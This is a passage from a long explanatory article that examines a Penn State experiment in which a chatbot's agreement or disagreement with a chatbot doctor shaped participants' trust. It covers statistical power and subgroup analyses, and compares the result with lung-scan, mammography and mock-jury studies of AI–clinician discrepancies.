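
Here n is the number of people in each group, and the answer is in standard deviations. "Reliably" means that the experiment would detect a true difference of this size 80% of the time, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, from the 80%.

With 135 people in two equal groups, n is 67.5 and the formula gives about 0.48. With three equal groups, n is 45 and the formula gives about 0.59. These figures and the others below are calculated from the sample size and are not results from the paper.

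A difference of 0.48 standard deviations is fairly large for a single short message. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher group would score above a randomly chosen person from the lower group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. For a difference of 0.59, the figure is 66%. Doctors could easily notice an effect smaller than either of these in their waiting rooms.

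If the true difference was only 0.2, like the made-up fall in trust above, an experiment with two groups of this size would detect it about 21% of the time. The researchers would have needed about 390 people in each group to detect it 80% of the time. The absence of a result from the abstracts is therefore poor evidence that there was no effect. For example, disagreement may have made the recommendation somewhat less credible without the experiment detecting it.

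The results that do pass the test tend to overstate the true effect. With two groups of this size, an observed difference must be at least 0.34 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least about 70% too large. A repeat of the experiment would probably find smaller effects, even if the original team did everything properly.

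The number of outcomes is another reason to treat the drop in perceived autonomy with caution. The two abstracts name seven: credibility, uncertainty, laziness, autonomy and the three kinds of trust. If CareBot's verdict affected none of them and the seven tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still appear to show an effect would be about 30% at the usual 5% threshold. Answers from the same person are usually related, so the real figure is probably lower. Researchers can correct for running several tests by setting a stricter threshold, but neither abstract mentions such a correction.

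All this assumes that the researchers simply compared averages. If they also adjusted for something that predicts participants' answers well, such as general trust in doctors, they could have detected somewhat smaller differences.

### Effects that appeared in only some participants

Both the conference abstract and Penn State's release include the condition that Dr. Alex had to seem human-like. The journal abstract gives the findings twice, first without any condition and then with this one, so the first version may just summarize the second.

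If the effects really were absent in everyone else, the average effect across the whole sample was weaker than in those who had it. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations in 55% of participants, and of zero in the rest, averages less than 0.3. In this experiment, a comparison of all participants would usually fail to detect an effect that small, so the findings depend heavily on the analysis by human-likeness.

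There is less data for that analysis. Chen said that more than half of participants saw the doctor as human-like, which suggests a roughly even split. The same formula can be used to calculate the result for an exactly even split.

| Smallest reliably detectable difference, in standard deviations (calculated) | Two equal groups | Three equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Between verdicts, among all 135 participants | 0.48 | 0.59 |
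| Between verdicts, among half of the participants | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Between the effect in one half and the effect in the other | 0.96 | 1.18 |

The last row applies to the claim that CareBot's verdict mattered only when the doctor seemed human-like. To show this, the researchers have to compare the effects in the two halves with each other. Finding a significant effect in one half and none in the other isn't enough, because with about 34 people per group in each half, luck alone could easily produce that pattern even if the true effects were identical. With a sample this size, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between the effects only if it were about a full standard deviation. To detect a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, they would need roughly four times as many participants, or 540.

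The team may not have split the sample. The journal abstract's phrase "more human-like" suggests a scale, and using each participant's exact rating keeps more information than sorting people into halves. That analysis would improve slightly on the figures in the table, but it would still have to estimate a difference between effects, which is harder than estimating one effect.

More participants wouldn't help if CareBot's verdict changed participants' ratings of how human-like Dr. Alex was. For example, hearing a machine contradict Dr. Alex might make the more sceptical participants see the doctor as just another machine. They would then not be counted in the "human-like" part of the disagreement group, while equally sceptical people would still be counted in the "human-like" part of the agreement group. Any difference between these two parts could then come from the different kinds of people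 in them. Collecting the ratings before CareBot gave its verdict would avoid this problem.

Penn State also reports that disagreement raised uncertainty especially strongly among people with great faith in machines. Sundar concludes that AI can have "tremendous authority in planting seeds of doubt" in patients' minds. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference between subgroups in a sample of 135, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?* also found that reactions depended on such beliefs. In that study, people with low or moderate faith in machines thought a doctor less competent and less trustworthy after reading that the doctor usually agreed with AI.

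## Why would an AI's verdict change what a patient thinks of the doctor?

Most patients can't check a doctor's reasoning, so they judge the doctor by other signs. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites interviews published by Mechanic and Meyer in 2000, in which people with serious illnesses often judged a physician's technical competence by reputation and manner. Dr. Alex had no reputation, and participants saw the doctor's manner in only one conversation. CareBot's verdict was one of the few other signs they had.

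### What each verdict suggests

If two advisers reach the same conclusion separately, it is less likely that the first one made a mistake. But a second adviser who only repeats the first adds no evidence. Dr. Alex had already recommended CBT when CareBot gave its verdict, so a suspicious participant might have wondered whether CareBot was built to agree with doctors.

A second opinion from an AI can also change how people judge care. Wenjing Chen, Jingjing Tong and Jingjun Xu (2026), in *Do Two AI Physicians Equal One Human Physician in Online Healthcare Consultations?*, ran an experiment on online care for depression. A single AI physician seemed less accurate and less caring than a human one, but two AI physicians working together did about as well as the human on both counts. The experiment drew on the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that several judgements combined are better than one. Oddly,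 the second AI also made the care seem more caring, which suggests that people may value the extra attention as well as the extra check.

Both of the Penn State team's abstracts report that agreement makes a doctor look lazy, but the reason is less obvious. One possible reason is that when Dr. Alex recommends CBT, asks CareBot, and still recommends CBT, the consultation has changed nothing, so the patient may see only a doctor who wanted someone else to do the checking. When CareBot disagrees, the consultation has at least produced a different opinion.

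Patients may also suspect that the doctor is relying on the AI. Participants in a study by Schaffernak and colleagues (2026) worried that mistaken AI output would bias physicians' judgement, and AI support seemed more acceptable when physicians visibly kept their independence. Dr. Alex largely met that standard by making a recommendation before consulting CareBot. But a doctor who reaches a conclusion alone can still seem to be avoiding the work of double-checking it.

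When an AI disagrees with a doctor, the patient has to work out why. Dr. Alex may have made a mistake, CareBot may have, or the question may have no clear answer. If it has none, that shouldn't count against the doctor, but it may if the doctor sounded sure. Dr. Alex had concluded that CBT was suitable, so a participant who then heard an objection could reasonably feel that the doctor had been overconfident.

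Disagreement may also make the doctor seem less in charge. The 2025 conference abstract reports that it lowered the doctor's perceived professional autonomy, and another study gives some support to the idea that autonomy matters to patients. *Effects of Agent Identity on Patients' Intention to Comply* (Du, Zhou and Han, 2025) compared advice from a human, an AI and a human with AI assistance, and identified the decision-maker's perceived autonomy as a mediator of patients' willingness to comply. However, it did not compare an AI that agrees with the doctor to one that disagrees.

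### Agency negotiation

Chen and colleagues discuss their results as a case of "agency negotiation", a phrase that builds on theoretical work by Sundar. Agency here means the power to act and decide. In *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020), Sundar argued that algorithms had made media more convenient but raised concerns about human control, and that researchers should study how to reconcile the two. When a music service picks the next song, for example, the listener saves effort but gives up a choice. *"Good" and "Bad" Machine Agency in the Context of Human-AI Communication* (Brandtzaeg, You and colleagues, 2023) defines machine agency as machines' ability to act autonomously and interact with users.

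A consultation with CareBot involves three parties instead of two. The doctor gives up some control by inviting a second judgement, CareBot's verdict either supports or challenges the doctor's decision, and the patient has to choose whose judgement to follow. On this view, the doctor gets less credit for effort when CareBot agrees, because a machine did part of the job, and loses authority when it disagrees, because the decision no longer seems to be the doctor's to make.

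*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), another paper that Sundar co-wrote, describes an imaginary app called HealthChecker that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends those diagnoses to the patient's own doctor for verification, so the doctor makes the final judgment. In the Penn State experiment, the AI checked the doctor instead, which could make CareBot look like the standard that Dr. Alex had to meet.

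Sundar's 2020 paper also separates a technology's symbolic effects from its enabling effects. Roughly, symbolic effects come from what a feature conveys just by being there, and enabling effects come from what it lets people do. The offer to consult CareBot may convey that the doctor's word isn't enough, whatever the verdict. If so, patients should react to the offer even without a verdict. The verdict then gives them a second judgement to use.

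Agency negotiation is a rather loose explanation. Dr. Alex hands over the same task whatever the verdict, so one might expect agreement to reduce perceived autonomy too, yet Chen and colleagues reported a reduction only for disagreement. One can fit the theory to this result by emphasizing who wins the argument instead of who does the work, but a theory that allows either emphasis will fit almost any result. Autonomy is also the measure closest to the idea, and the team left it out of the journal abstract while keeping the term "agency negotiation". A better test would vary who has control and keep the verdict the same. For example, the patient could ask for the AI opinion in half the sessions and the doctor could offer it in the other half.

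### How opposite effects can cancel

When an AI agrees with a doctor, patients may trust the doctor more for one reason and less for another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants rate everything from 1 to 7, and that agreement raises the recommendation's credibility by 0.5 points and the doctor's perceived laziness by 0.4 points. Suppose also that each extra point of credibility raises trust by 0.6 points and each extra point of perceived laziness lowers it by 0.5.

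| Perception (invented numbers) | Change after agreement | Trust per point | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation credibility | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.30 |
| Perceived laziness | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.10 |

The net gain of 0.10 is the difference between two opposing effects, each at least twice as large. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of one point, an experiment with 135 people in two groups would miss a difference of 0.10 about nine times in ten, and the researchers might conclude that agreement doesn't matter. The balance can also differ between patients. If someone finds laziness harder to forgive and loses 0.75 points of trust for each point of perceived laziness, the loss is 0.30 and agreement produces no net gain in trust.

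The figures for trust per point are the weak part of this calculation because participants weren't randomly assigned to feel uncertain or to find the advice credible. Some people enjoy a session and rate everything about it highly. If that habit accounted for half of the 0.6, each point of credibility would add only 0.3 points of trust. The first row would shrink to +0.15, and the total would become −0.05.

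So an error in these figures can make a gain in trust look like a loss, even though participants' trust ratings are unchanged. The same habit could also exaggerate how much laziness reduces trust, and then the total might stay positive. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell. Comparing the two groups' average trust directly avoids the problem, because it doesn't require knowing why trust differed.

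To find out why trust differed, researchers could directly change how participants see the doctor. In half the sessions, Dr. Alex could review the participant's answers before consulting CareBot, which should make the doctor seem more diligent. If these participants trusted the doctor more, whatever CareBot concluded, that would be much better evidence that seeming lazy reduces trust. But the review might also make the advice more credible, so the researchers would have to check that it had changed only how diligent the doctor seemed.

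### The machine heuristic

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves people from thinking a question through. Sundar described the machine heuristic in a 2008 chapter on how people judge what they find online. If a computer selected a news story, for example, readers may assume that no editor's bias affected the choice. Yang and Sundar connect the heuristic to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than humans.

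In *Machine heuristic* (2024), the same two researchers developed a seven-item questionnaire to measure how strongly someone holds this assumption. They also identified six sets of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Some of these are unfavorable, and researchers distinguish a positive machine heuristic from a negative one. A patient with the positive kind may think CareBot has no reason to flatter the doctor, while a patient with the negative kind may think CareBot is applying a rule to someone it doesn't understand.

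CareBot's disagreement caused the most uncertainty among people who thought machines were more accurate, objective and precise than humans. One simple explanation is that patients find an objection harder to dismiss when they respect its source.

Greater trust in machines should increase uncertainty only up to a point, though. A patient who thinks CareBot is useless can ignore it, while one who thinks it is infallible will conclude, perhaps confidently, that Dr. Alex was wrong about CBT. The most uncertain patients should be those who trust the doctor and the machine about equally and have no other way to decide between them. If belief in machines and uncertainty rose together in this experiment, then even the strongest believers probably still had some trust in Dr. Alex.

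The heuristic should strengthen the effect of agreement too, since an endorsement is more persuasive when it comes from a respected source. But Penn State mentions a stronger reaction among people who believe in machines only for disagreement. Perhaps participants already expected the doctor to be right, so agreement added little and disagreement surprised them. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference. The explanation would be more convincing if belief in machines had clearly strengthened both effects.

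Belief in machines may also reflect distrust of people. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2024) studied content moderation, the removal of unacceptable posts from online platforms, and found that users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. If the same is true of patients, the participants in the Penn State experiment who believed in machines may have had less confidence in doctors to begin with. CareBot's objection would then have confirmed a doubt they already had. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking participants before the session how much they trust doctors in general.

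People who trust AI also don't necessarily understand it. HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* reports that the researchers Chen and Cui suggest people who claim to know more about AI may distrust it in diagnosis because they are more aware of its limits. The researchers also suggest that some of these people may be confident in misconceptions. A patient's reaction to CareBot is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

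### A test with doctors' profiles

The 415-person study of doctors' online profiles partly tests these ideas. Cheng Chen, Yuan Sun, Peixin Hua and Yang Cheng presented it at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in January 2026. The first two names match the first two listed for the Penn State experiment, so it is best to treat the study as related work rather than an independent check.

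The researchers were interested in people who look up a doctor before a first visit. The statement about agreement with AI left the doctor's credibility much the same overall and had no significant effect on people's intention to visit. If agreement with AI simply corroborated a doctor's judgment, the effect should have been larger, because an endorsement covering many patients ought to be worth more than CareBot's opinion about one.

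But agreement with human experts had no significant effect either. Patients presumably care what experts think, so a percentage on a profile is probably a weak signal, whoever the doctor agrees with. Readers may expect any competent doctor to score about 90%, or they may wonder about the other 10%. We can therefore conclude little about AI in particular from the overall result.

The results by strength of belief are more informative, but only partly fit the theory. People with low or moderate belief in the positive machine heuristic rated the doctor lower after reading about agreement with AI, and were also less inclined to visit. That makes sense if they gave the AI's endorsement little weight but still disliked the doctor's association with it. The theory also suggests that strong believers should have thought more highly of the doctor. *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?* reports no such gain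 in its abstract, so strong belief may only have kept their opinion of the doctor from falling.

The other result is harder to explain. The doctor's ratings also fell among people with low belief in the negative machine heuristic, who don't think especially badly of machines. If dislike of machines caused the lower ratings, these people should have been the least likely to give them. Perhaps they had few opinions about machines and found the statement a strange thing to put on a profile. Or they might have thought AI was good enough to make the doctor seem unnecessary. These explanations are different, and if either has to be added to the theory after seeing the results, the theory didn't predict much.

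The profile study supports the general claim that the same AI endorsement can affect people differently depending on their beliefs about machines. It can't confirm the Penn State result about believers and disagreement, because none of its profiles described a doctor whom AI usually contradicted.

### Why did Dr. Alex have to seem human?

CareBot's verdict made a difference only when participants saw Dr. Alex as more human-like. For some of the effects, this almost follows from the meaning of the words. Laziness means not making an effort one could have made, so few people would call a calculator lazy, and only someone with a profession can have professional autonomy. Participants who saw Dr. Alex as software had little reason to change their ratings of Dr. Alex's laziness or autonomy when CareBot joined the conversation.

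This doesn't explain the effect on uncertainty, because someone who gets different answers from two calculators should be unsure of the sum. It doesn't explain the credibility result either, which is more puzzling given Wenjing Chen and colleagues' experiment with two AI physicians. For a participant who saw Dr. Alex as a machine, CareBot's agreement meant that two AIs had reached the same conclusion. Their results suggest this should have made the advice seem more accurate. But the AI physicians in that experiment worked as a pair, while CareBot appeared only at the end.

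Perhaps CareBot seemed like a real second opinion only when the first came from a human doctor. A doctor and a computer program have different strengths, so their agreement means more and their disagreement is harder to dismiss. Two chatbots on the same website might come from the same company and make the same mistakes. If they disagree, a user may assume it's a glitch.

All of these explanations assume that seeing Dr. Alex as human-like caused the stronger reactions. But the study didn't assign that impression at random, and participants who had it may simply have been more engaged. Someone who talks openly about a difficult job and tries the exercise is likely to find the doctor more lifelike, and to care more about CareBot's verdict on the advice, than someone who clicks through the session to get it over with. Engagement would then produce both the high rating for human-likeness and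 the strong reaction, even if seeming human made no difference.

Experience with chatbots could have a similar effect. Frequent users may be quicker to recognise that Dr. Alex is a chatbot, and they have probably seen AI systems disagree often enough not to be bothered by it. Another possible explanation is that people fill in questionnaires differently. Participants who avoid the ends of a scale would rate the doctor's human-likeness near the middle and would also show smaller differences on the other measures.

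The chat records could help researchers check whether engagement explains the reaction to CareBot. Engagement would be the better explanation if people who wrote longer and more personal messages reacted more strongly, regardless of how human they found Dr. Alex. A new experiment could vary the doctor's human-likeness by randomly assigning half the participants to a Dr. Alex with a photo and natural pauses, which the 2021 chatbots lacked, and half to a Dr. Alex without them. A photo might also make people more engaged, so the researchers would still need to measure engagement separately.

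In an ordinary clinic appointment, the doctor is plainly human and most patients are engaged, so an AI's disagreement should have an effect under both explanations. The explanations differ for online services, where a worried patient may believe that the doctor is a bot. Such a patient should hardly react to a second AI system's disagreement if the effect depends on human-likeness, but could be as unsettled as a patient in a clinic if it depends on engagement.

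## Do other studies find that disagreement with AI hurts the doctor?

Larger studies do find that people think less of doctors when AI contradicts them, but mostly when the AI flags a problem that the doctor doesn't see. None of these studies is about talking therapy. Nearly all are about scans, because a radiologist and an AI system can read the same image and reach different conclusions. They are still a useful check on the Penn State result, since the largest have more than ten times as many participants and some include a group whose doctor used no AI.

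### A disagreement over two millimetres

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. The scan always showed a small lump, or nodule, in the left lung. A 7 mm nodule was probably harmless, with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer, and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. A 9 mm nodule was suspicious, with a 5% to 15% risk, and the advice was to get a more detailed scan immediately.

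The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. In one, a radiologist working alone measured 7 mm. In another, the radiologist and a program called LungDetect AI both measured 7 mm. In the other two, they disagreed, with either the AI or the radiologist measuring 9 mm and recommending the immediate scan. Participants read the results in a medical report and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

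| | Agreement with the radiologist's advice (1–6) | Would recommend the radiologist (1–10) | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | Chose the test the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 7.24 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 7.40 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 6.47 | 6.82 | 47.9% |

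Only the last row differs significantly from the others. When the roles were reversed, the disagreement was just as large, but the radiologist did no worse than one who used no AI.

The published standard errors imply that agreement with the advice fell by about 0.4 standard deviations and the radiologist's rating by about 0.3. An experiment the size of Penn State's, with two equal groups, would detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. If CareBot's disagreement lowered trust in Dr. Alex by as much as the AI's alarm lowered the radiologist's rating, it isn't surprising that the journal abstract reports only an indirect fall in trust, through uncertainty.

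The last column also shows how persuasive each adviser was. When the radiologist worked alone and advised waiting, 37% of participants still wanted the immediate scan. That rose to 52% when the AI recommended the scan against the radiologist's advice, and to 64.5% when the radiologist recommended it and the AI did not. The radiologist's recommendation to scan immediately therefore persuaded more people than the AI's did, although the AI's was enough to hurt participants' opinion of the radiologist.

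Agreement with the AI brought the radiologist no significant benefit on any measure. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, so any benefit was probably small. Chen and colleagues, however, report that AI agreement made the recommendation more credible. Both results can hold if the Penn State experiment had no group without a second opinion, because the difference in credibility may then come entirely from the harm done by disagreement. In the lung experiment, the advice also scored higher after agreement (4.55) than after the AI's alarm (4.01), and comparison with the group without AI shows that the whole gap came from the alarm.

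Patients who consult an AI on their own sometimes describe a benefit when it agrees with their doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports an interview with a participant who had suspected that a virus was causing their stomach pain. An AI and a physician both attributed the pain to the participant's recent diet, and the participant said this made them trust the doctor more. The AI's answer may have had more influence because the patient had asked for it, whereas LungDetect AI was part of the radiologist's report. But people's explanations of why they trust someone are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

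### Patients who want more and patients who want less

Madanay and colleagues also asked participants whether they usually lean towards taking action or waiting, and towards doing everything possible or only what is necessary. They classed about 40% as "maximisers", who want more medical care, 19% as "minimisers", who want less, and the rest as in between.

These preferences strongly affected how participants reacted to a disagreement. When the radiologist advised more testing than the AI, maximisers' agreement with the advice was 0.82 points higher than that of people in between, and minimisers' was 0.43 points lower. The overall average of 4.63 therefore combines opposite reactions, and a radiologist who is more cautious than the AI may please some patients and annoy others.

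When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, maximisers' agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of people who were neither maximisers nor minimisers. Minimisers were not significantly more supportive than this middle group, even though the radiologist was offering the sort of care they usually prefer.

The researchers suggest that minimisers may have deferred to the AI because they thought it was more accurate, or that the suggestion of cancer may have frightened them into abandoning their usual preference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was compared with the radiologist.

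In the two versions where nobody recommended the immediate scan, preferences made no significant difference to agreement. Even maximisers largely accepted the advice to come back in six months unless an AI recommended the immediate scan. This suggests that they were reacting less to the radiologist's advice than to the thought of turning down a test that might find cancer.

### What this means for CareBot's objection

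CareBot disagreed about whether CBT suited the participant, but the accounts of the Penn State experiment don't describe it as recommending more or less treatment. A participant could have taken the objection to mean that they needed something stronger, such as medication, that they didn't need therapy for ordinary stress, or that a different therapy would work better.

If the disagreement alarmed only some participants, the average loss of trust could be too small for an experiment with 135 people to detect. Participants' treatment preferences would complicate this further, and neither the abstracts nor the press release mentions measuring them.

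The lung experiment gives reason to doubt that disagreement always lowers trust. Madanay and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, so their results don't challenge the finding that CareBot made people less certain. A patient could easily feel unsure after either kind of disagreement but trust the doctor less only when the doctor might be missing something dangerous.

The settings also differ in ways that could make the effect on trust larger or smaller. Patients often don't choose or speak to their radiologist, so they start with little goodwill towards the radiologist, whereas Dr. Alex had listened to each participant's problems. On the other hand, participants in the lung experiment only imagined being patients, and the researchers excluded 222 people who had finished the questionnaire in three minutes or less. The researchers expect people at higher risk of lung cancer to find it especially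 hard to accept a radiologist who is less worried than the AI.

### Breast screening

Two experiments on breast screening had similar results. In *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025) gave 339 people advice from a physician and an AI about whether to have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue for testing. When both recommended the biopsy, 99% chose to have it. That fell to 97% when only the physician recommended it, 66% when only the AI did, and 25% when both advised against it.

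When the physician recommended a biopsy and an AI advised against it, the share of participants who wanted one fell only from 99% to 97%. When the physician advised against a biopsy and the AI recommended it, the share rose from 25% to 66%. Participants generally trusted physicians more than AI, and the researchers attribute their willingness to follow the AI to risk aversion. Someone can follow the AI's advice without losing trust in the doctor. They may think the doctor is probably right and still want the biopsy, because missing a cancer is much worse than having an unnecessary procedure.

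The other experiment did measure trust. According to EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, Pesapane and colleagues (2026) gave 600 women who were having routine mammograms in Milan one of four imaginary reports. Trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale when the AI's result conflicted with the radiologist's. The share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, and the share who would seek a second opinion rose from 8.7% to 50%. An added explanation prevented much of this. The AI had presumably flagged something that the radiologist had not, since radiologists mostly use AI in mammography for that purpose.

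A drop of 17 points out of 100 is much larger than the lung experiment's 0.63 points out of 10, perhaps because these women were at a clinic for a real scan. Personal experience does seem to affect how people respond to such conflicts. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan et al., 2025), a survey of 518 screening patients, found that women who had had an abnormal mammogram were more inclined to book further tests when only the AI had found a problem. Their odds were about 11 times as high as other women's, but the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 46.

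### Blame after something goes wrong

Mock-jury experiments find an even clearer penalty, but they measure blame, not trust. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, which caused irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

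The researchers randomly assigned people to hear nothing about AI, hear that an AI had also found nothing, or hear that an AI had flagged the abnormality. Some also heard the AI's error rate. The figures below, from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), are the percentages who sided with the plaintiff against the radiologist.

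| What the mock jurors heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, plus how often it misses things | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

For lung cancer when the AI found nothing, 2 Minute Medicine gives 65.2% in one sentence and 63.5% in another. The table uses 63.5%, which fits the order of the brain-bleed figures.

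When the AI had caught the problem that the radiologist missed, the share of people siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI in the brain-bleed case and 13 points higher in the lung-cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the share was only 6 and 2 points lower than with no AI, and chance could explain those differences. The pattern was much the same in the lung-scan experiment, where agreement with the AI didn't help the doctor but an alarm from the AI hurt.

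Jurors were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rate. The rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI passed as normal that contain an abnormality. If that rate is low and the AI still missed this abnormality, it was probably hard to see. When the AI raises an alarm, the relevant figure is the share of its alarms that are false. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that false alarms are almost inevitable and that knowing how often they happen can temper the belief that the technology is always right.

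Jurors know that the doctor was wrong, but a patient in a consultation doesn't know whether to believe the doctor or the AI. Once it's known that a patient had a brain bleed, the AI's alarm is good evidence that a careful radiologist could have spotted it, so it's reasonable to blame the radiologist more. A patient who hears the same alarm before the diagnosis is settled has to consider that it may be false. Mock juries never judge the cases in which a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, because those cases don't end in a lawsuit.

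The jury results support the Penn State finding only loosely, because Dr. Alex's session involved no harm and never revealed whether CareBot was right. They are evidence that people give weight to an AI's disagreement with a doctor, but not that a patient who hears about the disagreement during treatment will stop trusting the doctor.

### Does it matter what the doctor did?

People may judge the treatment as well as the disagreement. Tobia and colleagues tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2021 experiment with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). In the story, a hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer.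 The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the woman is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

Rejecting the AI's advice made the doctor seem less reasonable when the AI had recommended the standard dose, but not when it had recommended the non-standard one. A doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment, so this result doesn't establish that disagreement matters only when the AI recommends normal practice.

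Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Among the 1,202 American jurors, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. With either dose, doctors who went against the AI scored 0.42 points lower, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The German results are less consistent. Among 1,358 members of the public, the penalty for going against the AI was 0.30 points for the standard dose and a negligible 0.07 for the non-standard one. Among 248 physicians, it was 0.24 for the standard dose, which could be chance, and about 0.76 for the non-standard one. Physicians were thus no more forgiving than the public of a colleague who went against the AI to give a non-standard dose.

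A smaller experiment suggests that the doctor's effort matters too, which is relevant to the "lazy" Dr. Alex. Bernstein worked on it with Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State's medical school who was not part of the CareBot team. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

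Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase from 53% to 75% is closer to 40%.

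In both versions the radiologist disagreed with the AI and was wrong, so the difference came from how the radiologist had worked. The second version had both an extra look at the scan and a judgement made before the AI could influence it, and it isn't clear which mattered. Dr. Alex also reached a conclusion before consulting CareBot, but the accounts of that experiment don't describe Dr. Alex going back over the case afterwards. If jurors were rewarding the extra look, Dr. Alex would not have benefited.

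Doctors' fear of blame could affect patients even if patients' trust doesn't change. Bernstein told Bettelheim that doctors might practise more "defensive medicine", ordering extra scans that raise costs and make patients anxious. Madanay and colleagues also worry that radiologists could avoid patients' disapproval by agreeing with the AI or by recommending more tests than it does, either of which can be bad for the patient.

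### Would a human second opinion do the same?

The Penn State experiment can't separate the effect of an AI's disagreement from the effect of disagreement in general, because every second opinion came from CareBot. Participants might have become just as unsure if a human colleague had objected to CBT.

Earlier research is mixed on whether the source of a second opinion matters. In a 2008 experiment by Probst and colleagues, which Madanay and colleagues cite, people thought less of clinicians who consulted a computer program for a second opinion, but not of those who consulted a human expert. This was long before most people had talked with a capable chatbot, so the result may mostly reflect attitudes to the software of the time. Madanay and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Juravle and colleagues, in which patients trusted the AI less when its second opinion contradicted the human clinician's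 diagnosis, so disagreement can reduce trust in the AI as well as in the doctor.

*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, a 2021 patient questionnaire, asked whose diagnosis should prevail if a physician and an AI disagreed. Of 229 patients, 67% chose the physician and fewer than 3% the AI, with most of the rest undecided. In the biopsy experiment, by contrast, 66% followed the AI against the physician. The difference may be partly because opinions of AI have improved since 2021. The questions are also very different, since backing doctors in general is much easier than turning down a test for a cancer that an AI may have found.

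The best direct comparison of human and AI second opinions comes from outside medicine. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI. In an experiment with 516 participants, some also saw a second opinion that the researchers attributed to either other people or another AI. Seeing a second opinion made people less likely to accept the first AI's mistakes, but also more likely to reject its correct advice. Both effects appeared whichever source the researchers named, and the content of the second opinion mattered more than its stated source.

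This is some evidence that disagreement itself causes most of the loss of trust. But the adviser being contradicted was an AI, which has no reputation for diligence to lose, and misjudging a film review is harmless. Participants could also read the review and judge it for themselves. Patients usually can't do that with a diagnosis, so they may pay more attention to who is giving the opinion.

Patients appear to want human checks more than AI ones. According to HealthDay's *Patients mainly prefer AI as second reader for screening mammogram*, 88.9% of the women in Ozcan and colleagues' survey wanted a radiologist to review an abnormality found by AI, but only 51.3% wanted AI to review one found by a radiologist. The lung and biopsy experiments also found that a doctor's alarm persuaded more people than an AI's. So an objection from a second radiologist might well hurt the first one more than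 an AI's objection does, but none of these experiments had one doctor contradict another. The profile study described earlier compared AI with human experts, but only when they agreed with the doctor.

A test would need at least four groups, in which either a human colleague or an AI agrees or disagrees with the doctor. The effect specific to AI is the drop in trust when the AI disagrees rather than agrees, minus the same drop for the colleague. Like the analysis by human-likeness, this needs a much larger sample than a simple comparison. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take roughly 3,100 people.

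In a chatbot version of this test, the human colleague would also have to be played by a chatbot, and participants who doubted that Dr. Alex was human would have little reason to believe that the colleague was. They might then react to both second opinions in the same way, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the source makes no difference.

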